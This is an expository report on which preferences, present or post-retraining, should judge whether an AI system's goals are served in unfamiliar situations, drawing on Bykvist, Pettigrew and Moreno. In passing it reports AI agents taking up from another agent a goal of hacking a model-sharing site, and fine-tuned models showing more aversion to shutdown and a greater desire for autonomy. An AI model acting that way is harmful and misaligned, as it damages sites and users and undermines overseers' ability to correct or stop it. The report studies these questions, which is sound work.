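# Which preferences to use when judging whether an AI system's goals are served in situations it has never met

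## What is being judged, and by what standard

Many researchers describe AI systems as having goals, meaning outcomes that a system tends to bring about across varied circumstances. A coding assistant that repairs broken programs in several languages, for different users and by different methods, has working programs as a goal in this sense. Judging whether a situation would serve a system's goals has practical uses. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for studying the preferences of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model may steer conversations towards tasks it prefers, or work less hard on others. Its preferences may also conflict with those of its users, support claims about its welfare, or give humans and AI systems a basis for trade.

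The question is harder when the system has never met the situation, because there is no record of how it behaves there, and the situation may change the preferences an assessor would use to judge it.

### Goals, preferences and utility

A preference is a comparison that belongs to a particular agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the standard form as "Agent A prefers X to Y". This differs from the claim that X is better than Y, which refers to no particular agent, and from calling X good or desired, which makes no comparison. An agent that can compare every pair of outcomes consistently has a ranking of them, which is the usual way to write down a goal. List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) similarly defines a desire as a representation of a target state, a ranking of possible states, or an assignment of utility to them.

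*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) makes the idea precise for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by maximising a numerical reward. It expresses a goal as a preference relation over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The relation doesn't refer to the system's environment, and it ranks all histories, including those that can't occur in that environment. It therefore makes sense to ask how a situation the system has never been in would rank, although a real system's preferences may not extend that far. The paper also distinguishes an agent's own goals, which are the ones at issue here, from the goals a designer has for it.

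A utility function attaches a number to each outcome so that a higher number means a more preferred outcome. If only the order counts, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent a ranking as well as 100, 7 and 0 do. Recording how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another takes more, and the usual method relies on gambles. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Bowling and colleagues restate, gives four conditions:

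- Completeness: the agent ranks every pair of options, possibly as equal.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison, with the same probability, does not alter the preference.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

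An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it had a utility function and ranked gambles by their average utility. Continuity gives a way to find the utilities. We can assign utility 1 to A, the best outcome, and 0 to C, the worst. If the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability 0.7 and C otherwise, then B has utility 0.7.

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, and the theorem fixes the numbers only up to a "positive affine transformation". You can multiply all the numbers by the same positive factor and add the same constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, without changing the preferences they describe. So a 6 in one agent's utility function need not mean the same as a 6 in another agent's, or in the same agent's after its preferences change.

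An outcome satisfies a goal to the extent that the agent ranks it highly. Satisfaction in this sense depends only on the ranking and what happens in the world, so the agent need not feel anything or even know that the outcome occurred.

### Preferences without consciousness

Wang and colleagues treat preferences as "dispositions to choose one thing over another" to leave aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. "Preference" has the same meaning in the rest of this report. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, similarly uses "want" in a purely behaviourist sense, without implying that the system feels anything when its goal is thwarted.

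Philosophers disagree about whether such dispositions count as preferences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, survey theories of belief and desire and find that most don't require a link to conscious experience. One exception is the hedonic theory of desire, on which wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a system without experiences would want nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "mentalist" position on which machines have no preferences because they have no states of mind, even if their behaviour fits the pattern of choosing by preference. Anyone who holds that view can read "preference" as "pattern of choice" throughout and still ask whether an outcome fits the pattern.

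A different worry is that the definition is too broad. A thermostat "chooses" to switch the heating on when the room is colder than its target, and a chess computer picks the move that scores best on its objective function. List does not call either a choice-making agent, because a purely mechanical description explains each equally well and is arguably simpler. His criterion adapts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains a thing's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. The ascription is warranted when it explains clearly more than the alternatives do. Language models are a contested case, because the same model may answer differently when a prompt is reworded, which suggests that no stable state lies behind the answers. List, following the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, regards this as largely an empirical question, which seems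 right.

Others object that software cannot have goals at all, and that any goal belongs to the human operator. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a paper inviting mathematicians into the field, cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence against this. Hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from a human. This makes it hard to assign the goal to an operator, though it does not prove that the agents had goals in any deep sense.

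### Behaviour, goal satisfaction and value

The subject here is whether an outcome in a new situation would serve the system's goals. This is easily confused with what the system would do in that situation and with whether serving its goals would be good.

*Math for AI safety* gives a simple case that separates behaviour from goals. When an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Suppose the agent misread a date. It booked a seat for Tuesday, but its goal was to get the traveller to a meeting on Wednesday. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire, which explains the difference: to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Behaviour therefore depends on both goals and beliefs, and a system with false beliefs can defeat its goals while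 acting faithfully on them. An outcome may also serve a system's goals very well even though the system would never choose it, because it does not know the option exists. An assessor with a perfect forecast of behaviour would still have to work out whether the system ranked the result highly.

Whether serving a system's goals benefits the system is a separate question. In an example that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take from the literature on well-being, a person wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that they are allergic to cherries. Eating the pie would satisfy the desire but do the person no good. How closely satisfaction tracks welfare depends on the theory of welfare. Hedonists count pleasure and pain, objective-list theorists count goods such as knowledge and achievement, and desire-satisfaction theorists count getting what one wants, sometimes with a correction for ignorance.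 Serving a system's goals comes close to benefiting it only on the last of these views. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), which tests models with welfare in mind, therefore treats a robust connection between preference satisfaction and welfare as an assumption of its approach.

Even if that assumption holds, it concerns only what is good for the system. If the agents in the Hugging Face attack had the goal of hacking the site, a successful break-in served that goal but harmed the site and its users.

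### How a situation can be new

This report uses an invented example from here on. A coding assistant works on research code for a group of scientists, and its developer is thinking of using it elsewhere.

Sometimes only the facts are new, as when the scientists adopt a programming language that appeared last month or hand over a project ten times larger than any before. The assistant's ranking still applies, so the assessor has to work out what would happen and find where that outcome falls in the ranking. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, gives a more exotic example in *models of preferences in distant situations*. He describes a future with spaceships but today's morality as basically today's world with more advanced technology.

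In other situations the system's concepts do not fit. Suppose the assistant has always pursued code that passes its tests, and now joins a project where it must write the tests itself. "Passes its tests" and "works" used to pick out nearly the same programs, but now they may not. Armstrong's *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* describes how, far from familiar circumstances, closely related terms start to mean different things and, in extreme cases, preferences can become nonsensical. The AXRP podcast episode *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives simpler examples, such as what becomes of "mass" once one learns special relativity, or whether a novel combination of sausage and bread counts as a hot dog. Extra information about the situation may not help, because the system's preferences may not rank the options at all, which would violate the completeness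 axiom of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

The system itself can also change. If the developer retrains the assistant for customer service, it might rank outcomes differently, and such changes can go beyond what the training examples contain. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding about models that researchers had fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to claim that they are conscious. The models then showed a more negative view of being shut down and a greater desire for autonomy, neither of which the examples had expressed. One result doesn't establish how common such side effects are, but it is reason enough not to infer a retrained system's preferences from its training data.

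A single deployment can be new in all these ways. For example, a customer-service assistant may encounter unfamiliar products, have to decide what "solving the problem" means when the problem is a customer's anger, and no longer want what it wanted before.

### Whose preferences count

Armstrong's *models of preferences in distant situations* contains a short example that brings out the choice of standard. A person, X, is rich enough to have a personal accountant. Consider three statements about what X would want if poor:

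- If X were poor, X would put consumption ahead of saving.
- X now says: "If I were poor, I would prioritise saving over consumption."
- X now says that, if poor, they would have their personal accountant draw up the best plan for poor people.

X would favour consumption if X were poor, which is a counterfactual preference, whereas X's present support for saving is an actual preference. X words this support as a forecast, and the forecast is wrong, but Armstrong takes it as a correct account of what X now prefers for that distant case. Armstrong discounts the remark about the accountant because it falsely assumes that poor people have personal accountants.

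If we discount a preference because it rests on a mistake, we might ask what X would want without the mistake, which is an idealised preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson, who defines a person's ideally considered preferences as those they would have after thorough deliberation, with full relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Full information does not obviously settle the dispute between saving and consumption. X could know exactly what poverty is like, know that a poor X would rather spend, and still prefer that a poor X save.

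Armstrong sees problems with both sides of that dispute. X does not have the counterfactual preference and may never have it. There may also be more than one such preference, since someone ruined by medical bills may want different things from someone who drank the money away or lost it on a dubious investment. The actual preference will change if X does become poor, and the poor X may then resent being held to the views of a richer self. Armstrong also worries that an AI system serving X could choose how X becomes poor and so influence the preferences it then satisfies. A developer has similar influence when the preferences are the AI system's own, because different ways of retraining the coding assistant for customer service could leave it with different preferences in that role.

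### The attitude table

In situation R, the assistant works on research code, as it does now. In situation S, a possible future, it has been retrained and works in customer service. To use invented numbers, the assistant scores R at 6 and S at 2 by its actual preferences. After retraining, it would score R at 3 and S at 8.

| | Score for R (research code) | Score for S (customer service) |
|---|---|---|
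| **Preferences the assistant has in R** | 6 | 2 |
| **Preferences the assistant would have in S** | 3 | 8 |

Each row shows every situation scored by one set of preferences. The top row shows that the assistant now prefers research code, and the bottom row shows that it would prefer customer service after retraining. Each column shows one situation scored by the different sets of preferences. In the right-hand column, customer service scores 2 by the assistant's present preferences and 8 by its later ones. The diagonal from top left (6) to bottom right (8) pairs each situation with the preferences the assistant would have in it. Idealised preferences are not in the table and would need at least one more row.

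The grid comes from *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), where Bykvist uses it to compare which of several possible lives is best for a person. His conclusions concern welfare, so they do not automatically apply to goal satisfaction, but the grid suits both. One of his cases has the same pattern as the assistant's. A philosopher must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life they take up. In another case, with the opposite pattern, an unmarried person would prefer to be single if they married and to be married if they stayed single.

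Bykvist acknowledges that the grid simplifies. Every cell has a number, which assumes that the agent in each situation has an attitude to every other situation. The grid also assumes that each attitude is to a situation as a whole and doesn't change while the situation lasts. A real AI system may break any of these assumptions, and before retraining, an assessor can observe only choices that result from the attitudes in the top row.

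Bykvist also does not assume, when he sets up the grid, that numbers in different rows are comparable. Numbers within a row are, so the present assistant's scores of 6 and 2 show that it prefers R. But if we halve both numbers in the bottom row, to 1.5 and 4, the retrained assistant's preferences stay the same, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number does not change the preferences it represents. The diagonal entries, however, change from 6 and 8 to 6 and 4, which moves the higher score from customer service to research code. Comparing the two diagonal entries therefore requires some reason, beyond the rankings themselves, for putting both rows on one scale.

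## Choosing between actual and counterfactual preferences

The attitude table has four scores for the coding assistant, and whether research code (R) or customer service (S) serves its goals better depends on which scores count. Let u(R, S) be the score for situation S under the preferences the assistant has in R. The first letter gives the row and the second gives the column, so u(R, R) = 6, u(R, S) = 2, u(S, R) = 3 and u(S, S) = 8.

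Most of the rules below come from work on well-being, and some of the arguments for them are weaker when the question is only whether an outcome serves a goal.

### Using the preferences the system has now

The fixed-actual rule uses only the top row of the table. R is better than S if u(R, R) > u(R, S). These values are 6 and 2, so research code serves the assistant's goals better.

The rule suits goals that an agent wants fulfilled even if it later stops having them. Bykvist gives the example of wanting to be honest and healthy in the future. A person can want this even for a future in which they have become dishonest and lazy and no longer care. If the assistant wants working programs in this way, a future in which it has stopped pursuing them is bad for that goal, however well that future suits the later version of the assistant.

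Bykvist's main objection is that the rule doesn't account for how much someone changes. The retrained assistant might share almost no preferences with the present one, but we would still use the present one's preferences to judge whether the retrained assistant's deployment goes well. The rule also can't give an answer when there are no actual preferences to consult. Bykvist's example is a child whom a couple could have conceived but didn't. We may want to compare two lives the child could have had, but the only actual preferences about them belong to other people. A developer faces the same problem when choosing between two designs for a model it hasn't yet trained.

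"Actual" can also refer to whichever situation comes about. If situation X comes about, R is better than S when u(X, R) > u(X, S). So if the developer leaves the assistant alone, R is better (6 against 2), and if it retrains the assistant, S is better (8 against 3). This is close to ordinary usage, since after retraining most people would call the new preferences the assistant's actual ones. But the developer would have to know what it was going to do before it could work out which option was better, so the answer would come too late to help it decide. Bykvist considers repairing this by choosing an option that would be at least as good as the others once chosen. Both R and S pass that test. In the marriage case, where the person always prefers the state they are not in, neither option passes.

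Another response is to keep both verdicts but make each relative to the preferences in its row. R is better than S relative to the preferences in row X if u(X, R) > u(X, S). R is then better relative to the assistant's present preferences, and S is better relative to the preferences it would have after retraining. These verdicts don't conflict, and reaching them doesn't require comparing rows. Bykvist regards this response as a last resort, because we want to know which life is simply better for the person. His objection is weaker for goals, since whether an outcome serves a goal always depends on some ranking. The full answer may be that S would serve the retrained assistant's goals but not the present assistant's, although this doesn't tell the developer what to do.

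### Where both versions agree

The dominance rule is meant to settle at least the cases in which the present and retrained versions agree. Under this rule, R is better than S if u(R, R) > u(R, S) and u(S, R) > u(S, S), so that the assistant would prefer R whichever situation came about. The rule does not rank R and S in the running example, because the two rows order them differently. It is attractive because it compares numbers only within a row.

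Bykvist shows that dominance conflicts with another plausible principle, which he calls World-Bound Well-Being. Under this principle, a person's life in a situation is good for them exactly when they would favour it while living it. In his tables, a positive number means the person favours a life, a negative number means they disfavour it, and zero means they are neutral. He considers a person with two possible lives, w1 and w2.

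| | Score for w1 | Score for w2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Preferences in w1** | 0 | −2 |
| **Preferences in w2** | 8 | 6 |

The proof has five steps:

1. In w1 the person is neutral about their life (0), so by World-Bound Well-Being that life is not good for them.
2. In w2 the person favours their life (6), so that life is good for them.
3. A life that isn't good for someone can't be better for them than a life that is, so w1 is not better than w2.
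4. The person prefers w1 to w2 in w1 (0 against −2) and also in w2 (8 against 6), so by dominance w1 is better than w2.
5. Therefore w1 both is and is not better than w2, which is a contradiction.

At least one of these claims must be rejected. In *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, Bykvist (2010) presents a similar inconsistency as a threat to any theory in which desires determine what is good for a person and preferences determine what is better.

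Someone who represents goals by von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities has an easy way out. The zero of such a utility function is arbitrary, so no number marks the point at which a situation becomes "good". World-Bound Well-Being then has no meaning and only comparisons are left. Economists often take this line about welfare too, but Bykvist argues that dominance gets into trouble without any help from the other principle. Suppose there are three possible situations, and the person would rank them as follows:

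- In w1: w3 first, then w1, then w2.
- In w2: w1 first, then w2, then w3.
- In w3: w2 first, then w3, then w1.

The person prefers w1 to w2 in both w1 and w2, so w1 is better than w2 by dominance. By the same reasoning, w2 is better than w3, and w3 is better than w1. These judgments form a cycle even though the person's ranking in each situation is consistent. If w1, w2 and w3 were three ways of deploying an AI system, a developer who always switched to the better one would keep switching among them forever.

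The circle arises because dominance uses only the rows for the two situations being compared. A stricter version could require agreement in all three rows, which would prevent circles as long as each ranking is transitive. But it wouldn't rank any pair in this example, and the preferences in w3 could prevent a comparison between w1 and w2.

Bykvist also describes a person who would score both lives at −20 if they led the first and both at 20 if they led the second. Whichever life they led, they would not prefer one to the other, so a theory based only on comparisons made from within each life implies that the two are equally good, even though the person would detest the first and love the second. The example can also apply to a system without feelings, because Bykvist's account of favouring something includes being motivated to bring it about, and disfavouring it includes being motivated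 to avoid it. One version of an assistant might work to end its own deployment while another worked to continue it, and looking only at the comparisons each version makes could miss this difference.

### Adding up the columns

The column-sum rule scores a situation by adding up every version's utility for it. R is better than S if u(R, R) + u(S, R) > u(R, S) + u(S, S). Here R gets 6 + 3 = 9 and S gets 2 + 8 = 10, so S is slightly better. The rule always produces a consistent ranking of the situations.

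Its weakness is that it counts preferences the system may never have. Suppose the developer could also retrain the assistant as a maths tutor, and the tutor would score R at 9 and S at 1. Adding those scores brings the totals to 18 for R and 11 for S, so the verdict switches to R. Yet the developer may not intend to build the tutor, and nothing about research code or customer service has changed. Bykvist makes the same point using a third possible life. If the attitudes in that life are no more informed, rational or autonomous than those in the first two, Bykvist sees no reason why they should affect a comparison between the first two.

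Restricting the rule to some of the possible versions does not solve the problem. Bykvist notes that if all logically possible attitudes counted, every favourable attitude to a life would have an equally strong unfavourable one to cancel it. Counting only attitudes that someone could bring about is more reasonable for people, whose characters are hard to change, but it rules out little for software, since a developer might be able to train versions with very different preferences.

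### The own-situation rule

Bykvist's own proposal is to use the diagonal, which means judging each situation by the preferences the assistant would have in it. He writes that each possible self should have a say, "but only about the world they inhabit". Research code (R) is better than customer service (S) if u(R, R) > u(S, S). The assistant would score research code at 6 while doing it and customer service at 8 while doing that, so customer service is better.

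He argues for this partly by elimination. The rule keeps World-Bound Well-Being and gives up dominance, which removes the contradiction. In the table with rows (0, −2) and (8, 6), w2 is better because 6 is greater than 0. The rule can't produce a circular ranking, since each situation gets a single number. The ranking doesn't depend on which situation comes about, and adding a maths tutor wouldn't change how R and S compare. The rule also handles the person who would detest one life and love the other.

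Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, applies the same idea to different times in one life and adds two arguments. The first is that the rule works even when a person at one time has no preferences about another. A child may be unable to grasp adult life, and an old person may not remember childhood, but we can still compare how each felt about their own time. This matters for AI systems because the present assistant may have no preference about an unfamiliar job. The second argument appeals to "resonance", the idea that a time can't be good for someone who is indifferent to it while living through it. That is plausible for welfare but doesn't carry over to goals, because an outcome can fulfil a goal after the agent has stopped having it.

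McKerlie (2007), *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’*, responds to Bykvist (2006), *Prudence for changing selves*, which deals with choices that shape the chooser's preferences. McKerlie broadly accepts Bykvist's view that if a choice will create one of two future selves with conflicting preferences, it is prudent to create the one with more well-being. But he questions how little weight Bykvist gives to comparative preferences. In one case, both possible future selves would prefer to be married, although the married self would hate his life and the unmarried self would love his. McKerlie suggests that Bykvist finds it obvious that the person should stay single because Bykvist gives comparative preferences no weight against simply wanting or not wanting something.

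One way to give them weight is to subtract points for regret. Suppose a person would score two lives at 5 and 2 if they led the first, and at 20 and 10 if they led the second. The own-situation rule compares 5 with 10 and picks the second life. But in that life the person would prefer the first by 10 points, and subtracting those points leaves 0, so the first life wins. Bykvist objects that each score already covers the whole life, including any regret, so the subtraction counts regret twice. He also objects that a third life can distort the result. In his example, a person would score w1 at 0 and w2 at 20 whichever of them came about, but in w2 would also score a third life at 100. The penalty in w2 is then 80, which leaves w2 at −60, while the penalty in w1 is only 20, which leaves w1 at −20. The regret rule therefore picks w1, although the person would prefer w2 in both situations. The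 rule doesn't change the verdict on the assistant, since each version ranks its own situation first.

Pettigrew (2018) raises a more serious objection in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book manuscript about decisions that may change what the chooser values. The objection is to a close relative of the own-situation rule that judges each moment by the values the person has at that moment. Pettigrew describes Aneri, who must choose between becoming a conservation officer and a police officer. Conservation work suits her present values fairly well. Police work doesn't, but it would change her values until it suited them slightly better than conservation suits her values now. Under this related rule, she must join the police, however drastically it changes her. Pettigrew finds this requirement too strong, and asks what it would mean to value something if one would readily give it up for values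 that are easier to satisfy.

The objection is stronger for software. A developer might train a version of the assistant that scores every situation at 100, and the own-situation rule would then rank any deployment of that version above leaving the assistant in research code. One could exclude preferences that arose in the wrong way, but that requires an account of which causes of change matter, which the table doesn't provide.

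### "Better for" and "better off"

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues that the diagonal looks right only because two questions have become mixed up. She criticizes Bykvist's 2022 paper on times, using an example from Thomas Nagel to which she adds numbers. In the example, a person has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age, and at each stage prefers the life they are leading.

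| | Score for youth | Score for old age |
|---|---|---|
| **Preferences when young** | 10 | −5 |
| **Preferences when old** | −3 | 7 |

Moreno measures how well off the person is at a certain time, given everything they care about then, by adding up the row, which gives 5 when young and 4 when old. She measures how good a period is for the person, given every attitude they ever have towards it, by adding up the column, which gives 7 for youth and 2 for old age. Both pairs add up to 9, so the two measures give the same total for the whole life. The diagonal entries, 10 and 7, don't correspond to either measure.

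The questions are easy to confuse because a period of life is both a time when someone has attitudes and something they have attitudes about. Moreno separates these roles with the example of someone who keeps a watch and a ring all their life. They like the watch and dislike the ring when young, and feel the reverse when old. We can sensibly ask how well the two objects together satisfy the attitudes the person has when young, and also how good the ring is for them over a lifetime.

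Bykvist has counterexamples to both kinds of sum. In the first, a person scores youth at −2 and old age at −4 when young, and scores them at 2 and 4 when old. The scores for each period add up to 0, although the person disliked youth while living it and likes old age, which looks like an improvement. Moreno replies that the two periods are equally good for the person, but that the person is better off when old, because the scores given when young add up to −6 and those given when old add up to 6. In the second, the person scores youth at −2 and old age at 2 when young, and scores them at −4 and 4 when old. The scores given at each age now add up to 0, but Moreno can say that the later period is better for the person, because the scores for youth add up to −6 and those for old age add up to 6.

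She also explains why the diagonal is tempting. A young person who loves grapes may rate "grapes in old age" highly, meaning only that they would enjoy grapes if they had them now, and not mind what their older self eats. When off-diagonal scores are hypothetical in this way, neither self cares what happens in the other's time, so only the diagonal matters. But if the young person really does care what happens in old age, Moreno sees no good reason to ignore this just because old age is in the future.

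Moreno's argument concerns times in one life, all of which occur, whereas R and S are alternatives, of which at most one occurs. Suppose the developer leaves the assistant in research code. The preferences behind u(S, R) = 3 then never exist, so R can't satisfy or frustrate them. Customer service never happens either, so u(R, S) = 2 applies to no real outcome. The sum of these scores and 6 measures neither how well off the assistant is nor how good R is for it. When situations are strict alternatives, only the diagonal pairs a preference that would exist with an outcome that would occur, so this part of her case against the diagonal does not apply.

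Retraining usually happens in sequence, though, with the assistant working on research code this month and moving to customer service next month. Its present preferences are actual, and if they really concern next month's work, the move frustrates them and the score u(R, S) = 2 should count for something. Whether u(S, R) = 3 also counts depends on whether the retrained assistant has preferences about its past. If the developer keeps both versions running side by side, each could have preferences about the other's work, and all four scores could matter.

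An assessor therefore needs to know what the score of 2 means. The assistant may dislike the idea of doing customer service while it still has its present preferences, which is like the young person's attitude to grapes. Or it may want its retrained successor not to do customer service. Only the second preference gives it a stake in what happens after retraining, and a question such as "Would you rather write code or answer complaints?" doesn't distinguish the two.

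### Averaging present and future utilities

Pettigrew's solution treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group whose values need combining. It scores each possible outcome by taking a weighted average of the utilities that the selves who exist in that outcome assign to it. If the outcome is uncertain, the chooser averages these scores, weighting each by how probable they currently think that outcome is. Pettigrew doesn't average beliefs across selves, because he argues that rational current beliefs already take account of what the chooser knows about past and future ones.

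Aneri now values police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joined the police, she would later value police work at 10. If her present self gets weight α, her future self gets 1 − α, and her past selves get none, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α). Conservation scores 5 whatever α is, because her values don't change if she chooses it. She should join the police if α is less than 5/7.

For the assistant, the formula gives:

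- Score of R = 6α + 6(1 − α) = 6
- Score of S = 2α + 8(1 − α) = 8 − 6α

S is better if α is less than 1/3. With all the weight on the present (α = 1), R scores 6 and S scores 2, as under the fixed-actual rule. With all the weight on the future (α = 0), R scores 6 and S scores 8, as under the own-situation rule. The formula therefore covers every compromise between the two rules. Unlike column sums, it leaves out what the retrained version would think of R, because no retrained version exists in R.

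The average also handles goals that are achieved late. Pettigrew describes a writer, Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but knows that she will stop caring about this once she finishes. If we judge each moment by her values at that moment, she never gets what she wants while she wants it, yet it is surely rational for her to write the book. An average that includes how her earlier selves value the whole outcome can count the finished novel as a benefit. An assistant that spends weeks on a software library and sees it finished only after retraining is in a similar position.

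Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance because rationality places almost no limits on the weights given to a person's different selves. Pettigrew argues that some weights are more reasonable than others, and that selves psychologically closer to the present one should get more. In his example, Fernando can bind himself now to giving part of his pension to charity, although he will later want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving closer selves more weight favours charity here. Burri reverses the case. Fernanda wants the portraits now but will later prefer charity, so the same weighting favours the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give her later preference more weight because it is morally better, but the theory allows the opposite weighting as well.

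The developer faces the same difficulty, since the formula doesn't show whether α should be above or below 1/3. Closeness is also hard to measure in software. A retrained model might share nearly all its knowledge and most of its internal parameters with the original but rank outcomes quite differently.

Pettigrew also asks that the outcomes include every detail that any of the selves ever cares about. The present assistant may not care whether customers are angry, but the retrained one may care a great deal. A description of S that leaves out whether customers are angry is therefore not detailed enough to support a single score.

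### Putting the rows on one scale

Several of these rules combine numbers from different rows, which so far have no common scale. We could halve the retrained assistant's scores of 3 and 8 to get 1.5 and 4, or subtract 3 from each to get 0 and 5, and its preferences would stay the same. But rescaling one row in these ways can change the verdicts of rules that combine rows.

| Rule | Original row (3, 8): R against S | Halved row (1.5, 4): R against S | Lowered row (0, 5): R against S |
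|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-actual | R (6 against 2) | R (6 against 2) | R (6 against 2) |
| Dominance | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Column sums | S (9 against 10) | R (7.5 against 6) | S (6 against 7) |
| Own-situation | S (6 against 8) | R (6 against 4) | R (6 against 5) |
| Weighted average, α = 1/4 | S (6 against 6.5) | R (6 against 3.5) | R (6 against 4.25) |

With the halved row, the weighted average of S is 4 − 2α, which is below 6 for every permitted weight. The change of units therefore removes every weighting on which S would win.

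Column sums add one number from each row to both R and S, so lowering a whole row leaves the difference between the totals unchanged. Comparing the sums therefore requires only a common unit across rows. The own-situation rule takes R's score from one row and S's from another, so it also requires a common zero. Pettigrew shows that his average likewise requires both, because which selves exist depends on what the person chooses.

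Bykvist partly answers this by setting zero at neutrality, which he suggests could mean indifference between a thing and its absence. We can then easily compare favouring something in one life with disfavouring something in another, without a common unit. If the assistant favoured research code while doing it and would disfavour customer service while doing that, halving the scores in a row would not affect the verdict. But both diagonal scores in the example are positive, so the unit matters. Bykvist replies that anyone who compares the strength of preferences across possible selves has the same problem. He also says that we compare the strength of attitudes all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. This second reply is less reassuring for software, because we have much less experience of judging how strong a model's preferences are. Even neutrality is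 hard to define for a model, since "the absence of customer service" might mean research code, another job or being switched off.

Pettigrew reviews several ways to fix a common scale, including one from the economist John Harsanyi that relies on empathy. A judge imagines being each person in each outcome and ranks these combinations. The judge's preferences between gambles over them then yield utilities on a single scale. For the assistant, the judge would compare being the present version in R with being the retrained version in S. Pettigrew doubts that people can always do this for their own future selves, and cites the philosopher L. A. Paul's view that some experiences change us in ways we can't imagine beforehand. A language model could easily produce such a ranking, but it would be hard to know whether the ranking was accurate. Harsanyi's method requires the judge's ranking of the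 outcomes for each person to match that person's own. A developer that can run both versions could check this, but a judge could pass the check and still misjudge how the two rows compare, because halving every number in a row doesn't change their order.

The zero–one rule gives each version's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. The developer could apply it mechanically, and halving or lowering the scores doesn't affect it. With only R and S on the list, each version gives its own situation 1 and the other 0, so the own-situation rule produces a tie. Adding a third possible job, which the present assistant scores at 10 and the retrained one at 4, breaks the tie. The present assistant then gives R only 0.5, while the retrained one still gives S 1, so S wins. The result depends on which outcomes are on the list. Pettigrew makes a similar objection about people, that merely imagining a more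 horrible outcome would raise the utility of a lemon ice cream.

Another proposal is to find fixed points, outcomes that both versions value equally. The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested this for comparing moral theories. Two such outcomes are enough to fix the zero and the unit, provided neither version is indifferent between them. Aneri might say that joining the police hasn't changed how much she values chocolate or vanilla ice cream. But a complete outcome also includes her job, and she now values every outcome with police work in it differently. Retraining poses the same problem if the assistant's view of its job affects how it values every complete outcome.

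Aneri may prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla by the same amount before and after, which would give both sets of values the same unit. For the assistant, the developer might look for some minor feature, such as clear error messages, that retraining shouldn't affect. The developer would still need evidence that the feature matters as much as before in absolute terms. If the retrained assistant gives up less of something else to get the feature, that wouldn't show that the feature matters less, because the other thing may have become more valuable. A common unit would support column sums but not the own-situation rule.

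Pettigrew's preferred method, matching intervals, fixes both the zero and the unit. It compares a change in how much someone values an outcome with the difference between two outcomes on their old scale. Suppose the present assistant scores S at 2 and some unpleasant job at −4, a difference of 6. If retraining raised the value of S by that amount, the retrained score for S is 2 + 6 = 8. Suppose it also scores R at 6 and some ideal job at 9, a difference of 3. If retraining lowered the value of R by that amount, the retrained score for R is 6 − 3 = 3. These two comparisons recover the original row and rule out the halved and lowered ones.

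The method requires someone who can judge how much a value has changed. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect this of people, who can often remember what they used to care about. A retrained model may have no memory of its earlier preferences, and its statements about them could be guesses. However, developers can keep the old version and give both versions the same choices, which people can't do with their past selves. That could measure each version's preferences very accurately, but even perfect measurements would not show how strong one version's preferences are compared with the other's.

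### Matching the rule to the decision

The fixed-actual rule is the right one if the developer wants to know whether retraining would frustrate the assistant's current goals. In the example, the retrained version's score of 8 is irrelevant to that question. The rule needs no common scale and can use existing evidence. It also uses the preferences most relevant to whether the present assistant would welcome the change, although what the assistant would do about it also depends on its beliefs.

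The own-situation rule applies when the question is which deployment would better suit the system in it. Someone who cares about the welfare of whichever version exists would naturally ask this. However, anyone who concludes in favour of S must defend the scale as well as the numbers, unless the assistant would favour one situation and disfavour the other.

A developer who wants to act on behalf of the assistant both before and after the change needs something like Pettigrew's average. Its most useful result may be the weight at which the better choice changes. Given a common scale, the developer can report that retraining is better if present preferences get less than a third of the weight. People who disagree about the weight can then see whether their disagreement affects the choice.

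Moreno's sums are useful when several periods or versions will actually exist. She would use the column to decide whether to add a period to someone's life, and the row to find when a person is worst off and most in need of comfort. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to add a spell of customer service to the assistant's schedule could add up the earlier and later versions' attitudes to that spell. To find which version its plans serve worst, the developer could add up how well the whole schedule satisfies each version's preferences.

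Dominance can still support a choice between two situations if both rows agree, no third situation creates a circle, and there is no sign that the system would favour only one of the two. If the rows disagree and nothing puts them on a common scale, the developer can report a separate verdict relative to each row. It may still have to choose between research code and customer service, but it cannot base that choice on the assistant's preferences alone.

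## Using the preferences the system would have if better informed

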